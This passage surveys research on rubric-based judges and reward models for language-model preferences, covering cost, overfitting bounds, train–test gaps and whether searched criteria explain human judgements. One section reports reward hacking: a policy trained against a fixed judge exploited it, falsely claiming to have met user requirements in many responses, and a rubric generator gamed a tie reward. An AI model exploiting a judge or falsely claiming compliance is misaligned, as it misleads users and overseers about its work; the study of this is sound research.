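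Suppose a search costs $20 and training a reward model costs $2,000, while a verdict costs 0.2 cents with a rubric and 0.01 cents with the reward model. The reward model recovers its extra cost after about a million verdicts. Someone who wants to understand a dataset, or to label a few thousand new pairs, will never need that many. A single reinforcement learning run can, since 500 steps with 250 questions each and eight responses per question require a million scores.

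For large jobs, a developer can also combine the two approaches by labelling pairs with a searched rubric and training a reward model on those labels. The judge is then needed only for a single round of labelling instead of for every later verdict, but the reward model may learn something other than the rubric.

A generated rubric is rarely the cheapest option if a fixed one works as well, because it adds the cost of training and another call for each prompt. It can save money if specific criteria allow a smaller judge to replace a larger one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.3%, and those trained with a 14-billion-parameter one averaged 69.0%. However, the smaller judge reproduced preferences much less accurately, scoring 46.0% on RewardBench2 compared with 67.6% for the larger one. A developer could therefore save money by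 training a policy with the smaller judge, but would still need the larger one for accurate verdicts.

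## Overfitting in search and in training

A rubric overfits when it reproduces the labels used to find it better than it reproduces new ones. People usually worry about overfitting in training, because a model with billions of weights can memorise its examples. A search over text can also overfit, even though it changes no weights, by choosing a rubric that matched the labels on the search pairs by chance or by writing details of those pairs into the criteria.

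Suppose 100 criteria have nothing to do with people's preferences, and each is right on half of all pairs. On a sample of 65 pairs, their accuracies will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 65% on average by luck, but it will average 50% on new pairs. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that researchers risk it when they try several prompts on the same labelled texts and report the best score.

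*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect for the prompt optimiser MIPROv2. On Banking77, a task of classifying bank customers' questions, MIPROv2 chose among its candidates using 16 validation examples. The winners appeared to be 5 points better than the starting program but were 1.6 points worse on held-out data. This overstatement of 6.6 points fell to 2.4 with 256 validation examples, although the difference could be due to chance.

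The second kind of overfitting is visible in the criteria themselves. A rubric that Clifford and colleagues obtained from PRISM conversations favours a response that "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures" and one with "practical cashflow management advice". Each criterion probably fits the pair of responses that prompted it and very few others.

Scores can also be inflated for reasons other than copied details. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), optimised prompts contained material memorised from the training questions, but an ablation showed that this material added no reward. The validation score still exceeded the held-out score by between 0.034 and 0.160, depending on the random seed. The likely cause was the winner's curse, since the optimiser picked its best prompt using only 24 tasks, scored by an inconsistent judge.

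### A bound for rubrics fixed in advance

We can limit how far luck can inflate a score if the candidates were fixed before anyone looked at the pairs. Let $a$ be a rubric's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all the pairs we might have drawn, and let $\hat a$ be its accuracy on $n$ independent pairs. Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$P\big(|\hat a-a|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

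With $M$ rubrics, the chance that at least one of them is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every gap is at most $\varepsilon$, including the gap for whichever rubric scores best. The table uses $\delta=0.05$.

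| What the search chooses | Possible results ($M$) | Pairs ($n$) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since there is one rubric | 1 | 65 | 0.17 |
| One criterion from 100 | 100 | 65 | 0.25 |
| One criterion from 100 | 100 | 324 | 0.11 |
| Thirty criteria from 100 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 324 | 0.31 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on that number only through a logarithm. With 65 pairs, going from one candidate to a hundred raises the limit from 17 points to 25. Halving the limit takes four times as many pairs.

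For greedy selection, $M$ has to count every set that the search could have returned, because different labels would have led it to try different sets. Selecting 30 criteria from 100 tries only 2,565 sets, and using that number for $M$ would make the limit in the last row too low, at 13 points.

The actual bias is often much smaller than such limits. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured it for automated machine learning, in which software searches for the best model for a dataset. Over 58 datasets, picking the best of 80 candidates by its test score inflated accuracy by 0.27 points on average, compared with a theoretical limit of 1.30. Part of the difference comes from how the study defined inflation, which it measured relative to a candidate already well chosen on validation data.

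Estimating the noise also helps interpret the gains that a search reports. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) calculates how large a gain chance alone would produce, given the number of attempts and the size of the validation set. When GEPA tried nine candidates on 100 questions, that gain was about 3.8 points. The observed gain was only 1.3 points, and the score on the test set fell by 0.8 points. Two other runs each gained 6.0 points on their selection data. In one, the gain was no larger than chance would typically produce, and it shrank to 0.4 points on the test set. In the other, the gain was well above the noise, and it was still 4.4 points on the test set.

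### When the search pairs also produced the candidates

Most searches break the bound's main condition, because the proposer reads the same pairs that are later used to score its criteria. Suppose a proposer wrote one line for each of 65 pairs, such as "select the story in which a cat knocks over a stack of plates". The rubric would reproduce all 65 labels but be useless on new pairs. If we treated it as a single rubric fixed in advance, the bound would put its true accuracy at 83% or more. Setting $M$ to 1 is a mistake here because the proposer would have written a different rubric if it had read different pairs.

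The simplest fix is to write the candidate criteria from one set of pairs and choose among them on a fresh set. The bound holds on the second set because the candidates are fixed before it is used. With 324 pairs split in half, the bound for choosing one criterion from 100 is 16 points. The split leaves the proposer with fewer pairs to learn from.

A single split doesn't fully protect a search that runs for many rounds, because the scores from each round influence the next candidates. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) addresses this by counting the messages that can pass from the validation data to the search. If the data can affect the result only through one of $M$ messages, at most $M$ results are possible, and the bound applies again. One way to keep $M$ small is the ladder mechanism, which reports only whether each candidate beat the best so far, not its exact score.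 If a search tests 40 rubrics on 324 pairs this way, there are at most $2^{40}$ possible records, which gives a bound of 22 points. With exact scores, the bound would be 60 points.

The other repair needs no fresh pairs. Before looking at the labels, we give every possible rubric $c$ a probability $P(c)$, and allow that rubric a share $\delta P(c)$ of the total chance of failure. The same derivation then gives, for all rubrics at once,

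$$|\hat a(c)-a(c)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(c)}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This holds even if the proposer wrote $c$ after reading the pairs, because it covers every text the proposer could have written. The term $\ln(1/P(c))$ is a description length, which is small for a rubric that was probable beforehand and large for one full of odd details.

The limit depends heavily on the choice of $P$. If all sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens are equally probable under $P$, the limit for a 60-token rubric on 324 pairs is slightly over 100 points, which rules out nothing. A language model gives ordinary sentences far more probability than a uniform distribution does. If it assigns each of five criteria a probability of $e^{-20}$, the limit falls to 40 points on 324 pairs and 7 points on 10,000.

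### Bounds for prompts on real data

This formula is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The general form also covers rubrics chosen at random, and replaces $\ln(1/P(c))$ with the KL divergence between the distribution over rubrics after the search and the one before it.

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies such a bound to CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. A greedy search extended the description of each class one token at a time, keeping the token that gave the best training accuracy. With a language model supplying $P$, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 32% on ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, which was within 6 points of the actual test error. The best earlier guarantee the paper lists for trained networks, without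 a data-dependent $P$, was 93%.

But ImageNet has over a million training images, while searches for criteria often have a few hundred labels. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found that this kind of bound becomes vacuous below about 1,000 examples. They tightened it by first giving the language model a sentence about the task, which made suitable prompts more probable. They then ran ProTeGi on a hate-speech dataset, once to maximise accuracy and once to minimise the bound itself. The table gives the bounds recalculated for 160 examples.

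| Goal of the search | Prompt | Training error | Test error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (written by hand) | "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64% |
| Accuracy | A 30-word question listing race, religion and other grounds | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95% |
| The bound | "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |

The long question had the lowest training error but did worse than the short one on the test, as the theory predicts, though the evidence is one dataset and apparently one run for each goal. The published bounds match the paper's formula only if its last term is halved. As printed, the formula gives 61% for the short question instead of the published 47%. Solving the inequality behind the formula directly gives 37%, so the theorem still guarantees something.

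Even a bound of 37% is far above the actual error of 11.2%. The bound for a preference rubric would be higher, because a rubric is longer than four words and typically gets about a third of the labels wrong. For datasets of a few hundred labels, these bounds are more useful for ranking candidates than for certifying one.

### Train–test gaps with thirty criteria

Clifford and colleagues measured the gap by scoring the same rubrics on the labels used in the search and on held-out labels. The figures are averages over 18 combinations of dataset and model, and the gaps are in percentage points.

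| Executor | ICAI, train | ICAI, test | Gap | ICAI+, train | ICAI+, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the rubric | 66.4% | 64.5% | 1.9 | 67.2% | 65.5% | 1.7 |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 8.8 | 70.2% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 5.1 | 67.6% | 62.5% | 5.1 |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 7.5 | 70.4% | 64.6% | 5.8 |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 5.2 | 67.2% | 62.3% | 4.9 |

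With ICAI's criteria, majority vote is 3.1 points more accurate than the judge on the training labels but 3.8 points less accurate on the test labels, so a researcher who used training accuracy to choose between them would pick the wrong one.

Majority vote loses so much partly because greedy selection chose the criteria to maximise majority vote's accuracy on those same labels. When Clifford and colleagues compared selection rules, majority vote's gap was 9.0 points with greedy selection and 4.1 with ranking by net votes, while the judge's gap hardly changed. The averages in that comparison differ slightly from those in the table. A little over half of majority vote's gap therefore seems to come from the greedy step. The rest could come from ranking, or from writing the criteria on the same pairs.

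In the run with DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, greedy selection picked 30 criteria. Half of them applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs, and their median accuracy was 100%. Such a criterion is attractive late in the selection because it can correct one or two close votes without changing any others. On the test set, at least half of the 30 applied to no pair. The criteria's average accuracy fell from 88.0% on the training set to 59.4% on the test set, and majority vote fell from 70.0% to 61.7%. The judge scored 67.3% on the training labels and 68.0% on the test labels.

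LightGBM and the decision tree can overfit further because they also learn how to combine the votes. In the DeepSeek run on PRISM, LightGBM reproduced 80.4% of the training labels but only 64.5% of the test labels.

The judge is less prone to overfitting because much of its accuracy comes from preferences it had before the search, which can't overfit to the search labels. It can also ignore a criterion that seems irrelevant or silly, whereas a majority vote counts every vote equally. But we can learn little about the rubric from the judge's small gap, because a judge that ignored the rubric altogether would have no gap on average.

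ICAI+ narrows the gap for majority vote, perhaps because its criteria apply to more pairs or because it selects them from a smaller pool. Greedy selection takes 30 criteria from a pool of 100 with ICAI and from a pool of 50 with ICAI+, which lowers the number of possible sets from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10¹³. On 800 pairs, this alone would lower the finite-candidate limit from 20 points to 15. Running ICAI with a pool of 50 would separate the two explanations.

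### Trained generators: accurate but less faithful

A trained generator has far more capacity to memorise than a short rubric. If we count every setting of 8 billion weights at 16 bits each as a candidate, the finite-candidate limit on the gap exceeds 1,000 for 35,700 pairs, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1. Large networks often do well on new data for reasons that counting their possible settings can't explain, so a limit this large doesn't mean that the generator will overfit.

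Training can also go wrong because the reward favours rubrics that separate two particular responses, even if they don't describe what the task requires. Held-out labels don't reveal this failure. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, measured both properties before and after reinforcement learning.

The ReVeR system has a generator and a judge, each with 4 billion parameters. The generator first learns to imitate rubrics that a stronger model wrote from the instruction alone. Preference labels are used only to filter those examples. Each criterion is either a hard rule, which a response passes or fails, or a principle, scored from 0 to 100. The response that meets more hard rules wins, and principles break ties. In the second stage, the judge is frozen and the generator trains on labels from HelpSteer2. The reward for a rubric is 1 if the preferred response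 scores higher, and 0 if it ties or scores lower.

The test of faithfulness used RubricBench, a benchmark in which experts wrote a rubric for each instruction. A matching program checked whether each generated criterion meant the same as one of the experts' criteria.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average of eleven tests | 68.1% | 69.1% |
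| Match with expert rubrics, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert rubrics, instruction following (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Tied pairs, chat | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Tied pairs, instruction following | 4.1% | 1.4% |

Accuracy rose slightly while the rubrics moved away from the experts'. Liu and Wang attribute this to the reward for ties. A tie scores 0, but breaking it at random would score 0.5 on average, so the generator gains from adding almost any graded principle. After training, RubricBench verdicts decided by principles were right 49.5% of the time on chat and 46.5% on instruction following, no better than chance. Verdicts decided by hard rules were right 58.5% and 77.1% of the time. Principles did better on the wider set of benchmarks, where they favoured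 the preferred response in 58% to 59% of the pairs that hard rules left tied.

The new criteria were also more generic. Words such as "accurately", "practical" and "engaging" became more common, while the generator dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. Some of the measured decline may be due to a strict matching program. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts had a criterion about a clear step-by-step structure, and the program did not count a criterion about being "sufficiently clear and organized" to follow as a match. But the shift from hard rules to principles doesn't depend on the matching program.

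Accuracy did not always fall when faithfulness did. On the 39 instruction-following prompts where the match with the experts fell most, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 55.6%. On the 100 chat prompts where the match fell most, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.7%. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so differences this small may not appear in another run.

A generator can also go wrong if it learns from rubrics written to explain why one response beat another, because these tend to omit requirements that both responses met or both missed. Liu and Wang think that Rubric-ARM inherits this bias from its training data. Compared with the experts' rubrics, its rubrics had F1 scores of 23.6 on chat and 34.9 on instruction following, lower than ReVeR's. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. Rubric-ARM's rubric required the response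 to multiply an annual amount, which the user hadn't mentioned, by the number of years. Its judge then preferred a response with a wrong figure to one that asked for the missing details.

A policy trained against a fixed judge can exploit the judge's weaknesses too. Liu and Wang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Rubric-ARM's verdicts as the reward. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 9.1 points, or 2.5 after a correction for style, but the share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. After training, the model explicitly claimed to have met the user's requirements in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, compared with 1 before training.

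With ReVeR's rewards, such claims appeared at most twice. Liu and Wang point out that ReVeR's judge can run a program to count words or letters, and a false claim can't change the count. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rubric-RM's judge has no such tool and its policy made only one such claim. When Liu and Wang instead used Rubric-ARM to rank a fixed set of responses for DPO, the policy's average score improved. This suggests that the damage came from optimising repeatedly against the judge, which gave the policy many chances to produce responses that the judge scored too highly.

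### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Using separate data for selection is the best-supported way to limit overfitting. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the overstatement was smaller with 256 validation examples than with 16 on both tasks, although the difference on Banking77 was not significant by itself. SPLICE's proposer never sees the selection examples, so it can't copy details from them. Acharya and colleagues note that the winner's score on those examples is still biased upward, so their design reserves a third set for the final results. With only 65 labels, a three-way split leaves about 20 in each set, and collecting more labels would probably help more than any change to the search.

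Length penalties have a clear rationale but less direct evidence. SPLICE subtracts $\lambda\kappa$ from a prompt's score, where $\kappa$ is its growth relative to the original length. If the most accurate prompt $x^*$ is three times the original length, then $\kappa(x^*)=2$, and with $\lambda=0.02$ the penalty can reduce true accuracy by at most 4 points. This limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't show that the penalty reduces overfitting. The hate-speech experiment is better evidence, but it penalised improbable text rather than length. Akinwande and colleagues also found that accuracy fell very little when they restricted their search to tokens with high probability under a language model.

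Findeis and colleagues use a 10% coverage threshold to remove criteria that fit only one or two pairs. The DeepSeek run on AlpacaEval shows the kind of criteria that can survive without a threshold. The threshold should be a number of votes rather than a percentage, because the reliability of a measured accuracy depends on how many votes it is based on. At 10%, a criterion needs about seven votes on 65 pairs, which gives a standard error of 19 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the 32 or so votes it needs on 324 pairs. A minimum of around 30 votes would be safer, though in a small dataset it would also exclude reasons that are real but rare.

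Early stopping has weaker support. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, stopping after 10 attempts instead of 100 still leaves about 60% of the expected inflation in the best score. In one run in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, the optimiser accepted a single edit, which raised the selection score by 0.8 points and lowered the test score by 6.2. Stopping after the first success would not have prevented this, but requiring each gain to exceed the noise probably would have. Limiting the number of criteria seems more useful. On Chatbot Arena, Clifford and colleagues found that majority vote became less accurate beyond 20 to 30 criteria, because weaker criteria began to outvote better ones.

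Tests on other datasets or topics can detect overly specific criteria but don't prevent them. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* used test topics that didn't appear in the search, and its gaps varied widely, which shows that one run isn't enough. It also proposes, but doesn't test, a penalty for prompts that share wording with the training questions. The copied material earned no reward there, so the penalty might remove it from the prompts without narrowing the gap.

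Testing on other datasets also failed to reveal the problem in ReVeR. Its generator was trained on HelpSteer2, and its average accuracy on other benchmarks rose even as its rubrics became less faithful, which only the comparison with expert rubrics showed.

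## Whether the criteria found explain the judgements

Held-out labels can reveal that a rubric fitted its search pairs by luck. They can't reveal that it predicts people's choices for the wrong reason, because a misleading pattern in the search pairs is usually present in the held-out pairs too. Someone who says that a rubric "explains" a set of preference labels may be making any of these claims:

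- An executor reproduces the labels when it is given the rubric.
- The rubric states a rule that fits the labels, so anyone who applied it as written would make the same choices.
- The rubric states what moved the annotators.

Reconstruction accuracy is direct evidence only that a judge model given the rubric can reproduce the human labels. The model could score well by ignoring the rubric and relying on its own preferences, so we need evidence that the rubric's text determines the model's choices before we can say it states a rule. Showing that the rubric gives people's actual reasons for their judgements requires evidence beyond the labels.

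### When length and detail rise together

Suppose that in each of eight labelled pairs the longer response is also the more detailed one, and that people preferred it in six. "Select the longer response" and "select the more detailed response" then lead to the same choice in every pair and both match 75% of the labels, so we can't use these labels to decide which criterion better explains the judgements.

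We can separate the effects of length and detail by editing a response so that the two no longer go together, and then asking people to choose again.

| Edit | If length moved people | If detail moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Pad the less detailed response with repetition until it is the longer one | More people choose the padded response | Most still choose the detailed one |
| Shorten the detailed response, keeping every fact, until it is the shorter one | More people choose the other response | Most still choose the detailed one |

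Each edit has side effects. Padding makes a response repetitive, so people who dislike repetition would seem to care about detail, and heavy cutting can make a response curt. The result is more convincing if both edits support the same conclusion. People also have to judge the edited responses, because a judge model's verdicts would show only what influences that model.

The searches described so far reuse choices that people have already made, so they can't include this step. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show causality, and their software displays a warning about this whenever it generates a rubric.

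Length is a plausible explanation for human judgements in real data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward. After adjustment for the prompt, the model and the response's position, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for relevance and 1.58 for coherence. The survey of stated preferences had not asked about length.

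That result doesn't prove that people reward length for its own sake, since longer responses may have had strengths that the study measured poorly. But length was probably not just a proxy for the strengths the study did measure. Adding seven measures of text quality raised the share of variance explained within conversations by 3.1 percentage points. Adding length, formatting and the other features missing from the survey instead raised it by 3.6 points. Adding both sets raised it by 6.1 points, nearly the sum of the two increases.

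Sometimes the annotators' own reasons contradict the obvious criterion. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a case in which the labels suggest that annotators wanted a more detailed response, but their written reasons concerned openness and a tone that wasn't dismissive, not detail. A proposer that saw only the responses and the label could easily have written the wrong criterion, and that criterion might still have predicted the labels well.

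Written reasons aren't conclusive either, because people may not know why they made a judgement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) supplements preference labels with a record of how annotators read. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the annotator focused on a bizarre claim about mayonnaise in the response they later chose. The record suggests the annotator noticed the claim, but it doesn't show whether they chose the response because of it or despite it.

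### The same criteria under different executors

Clifford and colleagues tested whether a rubric states a definite rule by keeping its criteria fixed and changing the method that applied them. A judge that read ICAI's criteria agreed with a majority vote over the same criteria on 73.4% of test pairs, averaged over PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. With the rewritten criteria from ICAI+, the average was 78.4%.

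Whenever two executors disagree about a pair, exactly one of them matches the label. We can therefore combine these figures with each executor's accuracy to work out how often each was right:

| Share of test pairs | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.3% | 54.3% |
| Only the judge right | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| Only majority vote right | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Both wrong | 24.1% | 24.1% |

When the judge disagreed with the majority vote, it was right 57% of the time with ICAI's criteria and 52% with ICAI+'s. The judge was adding something to ICAI's criteria, and Clifford and colleagues suggest that it filled in missing criteria and settled conflicts according to its own preferences. With ICAI+, the judge was barely better than chance when it disagreed with the vote, but it still did so on more than a fifth of pairs.

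The improvement in agreement may overstate how much clearer the rewritten criteria are. ICAI's criteria apply to about 14% of training pairs on average, so a pair gets around four votes from thirty criteria, compared with around fifteen with ICAI+. Tied pairs and pairs without votes must be more common with ICAI, and the majority vote picks response A for these pairs. Measuring agreement only on pairs with a clear majority would show how much of the improvement comes from having more votes.

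Even with plenty of votes, a flat list doesn't resolve conflicts between criteria. If one criterion favours concrete details and another favours direct language, the list doesn't specify which matters more, whether that depends on the prompt, or whether several weak reasons can outweigh a strong one. Each executor resolves these questions differently, so the same thirty sentences can represent several different rules.

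ICAI+ puts some of the missing priority order into the criteria themselves. One criterion favours responses that follow numerical constraints "unless it introduces factual inaccuracies or omits key elements", which ranks accuracy and completeness above the constraints. But thirty criteria form 435 pairs that could conflict, and a few "unless" clauses can settle only a small share of them.

### Why a small decision tree can't count votes

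One possible remedy is a decision tree, which makes the order of the criteria explicit. The vote of one criterion determines which criterion to check next, until the path ends at a *leaf*, which gives the verdict. Anyone can follow the path that led to a choice, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs a very large number of leaves to reproduce a majority vote.

Take an odd number $d$ of criteria, each of which votes A or B. A leaf with the verdict A can be correct only if the tree has already seen at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A. Otherwise all the unseen votes could go to B and give B the majority. At most $(d-1)/2$ votes remain unseen at such a leaf, so it covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ patterns of votes. Half of all patterns, $2^{d-1}$ of them, have a majority for A. The number of leaves is therefore at least

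$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{2^{(d-1)/2}}=2^{(d-1)/2}.$$

With 29 criteria, the lower bound is 16,384 leaves, while the largest training sets in these experiments had 800 pairs. The smallest exact tree is far larger than this bound. It has about 155 million leaves, even though it stops as soon as one side has 15 votes. A priority vote over 30 criteria needs only 61 leaves, because the tree goes down the list until it reaches a criterion that applies.

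Limiting a tree's size makes it more like a priority rule, though a tree small enough to read can approximate a majority vote, especially when few criteria apply to each pair. With ICAI+, the fitted trees agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of test pairs and with the majority vote on 83.7%. LightGBM, which can approximate counting because it adds up many trees, agreed with the majority vote on 89.9%.

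The limit on a fitted tree's size could put accuracy at the top and formatting further down even if annotators had weighed every consideration equally, so that order doesn't show that they put accuracy first when deciding. The trees were also less accurate than the majority vote, by 2.3 points with ICAI+, so the evidence doesn't favour the priority rule.

### The same criteria under different annotator models

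Clifford and colleagues also sampled criteria written by each of the six models and had all six vote on them. When two models both marked a criterion as applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time for ICAI's criteria and 73.0% for ICAI+'s. When a single model voted twice, its votes agreed 80.5% of the time.

A rough calculation separates noise from differences in interpretation. If each model has a fixed interpretation of each criterion but reports the opposite vote at random about 11% of the time, it will agree with itself on 80.5% of votes. Two such models would agree on 72.2% of votes if their interpretations led to different votes about 14% of the time.

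Some of the apparent difference in interpretation may come from weak models applying criteria badly. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest, agreed with the others on only about 66% of votes under either method. Without it, average agreement rises to 75.1% for ICAI and 76.5% for ICAI+. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% of votes for ICAI's criteria, almost as often as a model agrees with itself.

The models also disagreed about whether a criterion applied at all. Two models gave the same answer 82.8% of the time for ICAI criteria and 80.9% for ICAI+ criteria, while a model asked twice repeated its answer 87.0% of the time. The longer, more conditional ICAI+ criteria may be harder to apply, since the lower agreement on them came largely from GPT-5.4-nano.

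Clifford and colleagues didn't ask people to vote on the criteria, which would be the most relevant test of whether a rubric explains anything to a human reader. If GPT-4o applies "select the response that provides a conclusive and meaningful resolution" differently from how a person reading the rubric would, the criterion's measured accuracy holds only for GPT-4o's use of it. A researcher could have people vote on a few dozen pairs for each criterion and keep the criteria on which people and the annotator model agree.

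### Different criteria, similar accuracy

The criteria also depend on which model writes them. On PRISM, judges using rubrics from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels, respectively. DeepSeek's rubric emphasises understanding the user's concern, personal relationships and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's favours inviting the user to say more, avoiding repetition and giving practical advice on topics such as maintenance. Findeis and colleagues link this problem to the *Rashomon effect*, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well.

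Two rubrics with equal accuracy can lead to different choices. At 65.7% and 66.0%, the two judges could disagree on anything from 0.3% to 68.3% of pairs. If they disagreed often, each rubric might capture something the other missed. If they rarely disagreed, both judges might have been relying on preferences the models already shared. Clifford and colleagues chose this example because the accuracies were close, but they don't report how often the judges agreed. They also give no result for either judge without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the criteria contributed.

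### Searches that find shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label but has little to do with quality. *UNMASK* (2026), which concerns shortcuts in text classifiers, lists patterns that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. In mathematics, responses that contained "let me help you solve this step by step" had about 23 times higher odds of being chosen. The phrase probably marks the style of a model that was often right, and does not itself contribute to a solution. A search could easily turn it into a sensible-sounding criterion about working step by step.

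In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from each of several well-written scientific papers and had a language model write a replacement. They then searched for rubrics that scored the original above the replacement. No annotator compared the two versions, and the labels rest on the assumption that the expert's version is better. The obvious danger is that a criterion could predict these labels just by detecting model-written text.

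Before the search, judges with no rubric preferred the model's version to the expert's in between 63.5% and 84.6% of cases, and ordinary generated rubrics favoured it every time. Li and colleagues then optimised a *meta-prompt*, the instructions from which a language model writes a rubric for each missing section. In each of seven rounds, Kimi-K2.6 rewrote these instructions to raise the expert's score relative to the model's. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rubrics and the replacement sections, and judged both versions. The search used 32 sections from eight papers, with 20 from five other papers for validation.

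On the validation sections, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The fall in the model's score accounts for about three-quarters of the change in the gap between them. That gap (experts minus model) went from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76 in the fifth round. The final scores differ by only 2.3, so they may come from a later round.

The optimised instructions require a rubric to separate "genuinely excellent human writing from competent model completions" and describe how models usually win. They treat accurate detail that belongs in another section as a severe error, and leaving things out as good judgement. Kimi-K2.6 was instructed to widen the gap between the two for reasons of genuine quality, but the score rewarded any criterion that penalised the model's habits, whether or not readers minded them.

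Good evidence suggests that some of the criteria reflect quality. The experts outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points for the best-written papers, 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for poor ones. A rubric that only detected human authorship should have favoured all three groups about equally. However, Muse Spark 1.1 had rated the papers' quality, so the rubrics and the ratings may both reflect its preferences. The rubrics also favoured the experts when GPT-5.6 replaced Muse Spark 1.1 as the judge.

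Li and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write sections that score well under the rubrics. In a blind comparison on sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. They complained that the original model often wrote a short version of the whole paper, which the criteria penalise. The readers were few and had designed the method, but the result is too lopsided to be chance.

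Later rounds suggest that the criteria don't describe a fixed standard of expert writing. After the first round of training, Li and colleagues optimised new instructions to separate the experts from the trained model. Under the resulting rubrics, the trained model scored 7.0 on a scale where the experts score 10, but seven of nine models that had not gone through this training scored above 10. GPT-5.6, which was also the judge, scored highest at 11.5. To guard against rubrics that place other models above the experts, Li and colleagues rank each model on its lowest score from three rounds of rubrics.

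Their experiment on fiction shows that a rubric can miss differences from human writing, such as sentence length. Training raised the model's rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, but it also lengthened the model's average sentence from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. A second reward, computed directly from features such as sentence length, brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

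### Seeing the winner before writing the criteria

The way a proposer receives its examples can also introduce shortcuts. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Rubric System* that criteria derived from chosen and rejected responses can inherit "preference-direction artifacts". A proposer that knows which response won can present any difference between the two as a reason for the win. They make this objection to both Auto-Rubric and the method behind Rubric-RM, which trains its rubric writer.

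*Aligning Autoresearch* offers some support for this. In one variant, the model that wrote the rubrics could also read the expert's section. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the experts' lead on validation sections rose from 1.79 to 2.49 points, and with Muse Spark 1.1 it rose from 1.35 to 2.51. The larger lead could mean that the model learned from the expert's section what the task required, or only that it described that section in its rubrics.

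Jia and colleagues' own system, OpenRS, avoids showing the label to the rubric writer. For each pair, a language model first lists the differences between the responses. It then writes weighted criteria for that pair under a general set of instructions, and scores the two responses against each other on every criterion. A fixed formula combines the scores. Preference labels affect only the general instructions, which a search revises using overall accuracy on about 2,000 labelled pairs. (The model that proposes the revisions is trained by reinforcement learning, so this search isn't gradient-free.)

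OpenRS scored 90.7% on RewardBench2. Accuracy fell to 88.9% without the list of differences, and to 86.2% when the model wrote its criteria from the prompt alone. So the criteria predict better when they address the actual differences, but these comparisons don't test the objection. To test it, Jia and colleagues would have to show the rubric writer the label during the search, keep everything else the same, and test the resulting criteria on edited responses.

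Even when the label is withheld, the criteria may still not explain the judgements. Jia and colleagues admit that a model that sees both responses may form an implicit preference before it writes any criteria. It could then choose criteria to justify it. The search over general instructions can also keep a shortcut that raises accuracy, even though the model proposing the revisions never sees the labelled pairs.

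### What the criteria are still good for

A criterion can be useful for auditing a dataset even if no annotator had it in mind, as long as it predicts the labels on new pairs. If "select the response that includes redundant information" does so, a developer should worry about training on those labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about judges, which can learn to rely on a feature that merely correlates with people's preferences.

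ICAI also recovered known rules from synthetic data, which shows that a search can find the real reason for judgements when there is one. But those rules had few rival explanations, so the result gives little evidence about whether a search can separate reasons that usually occur together, such as length and detail.

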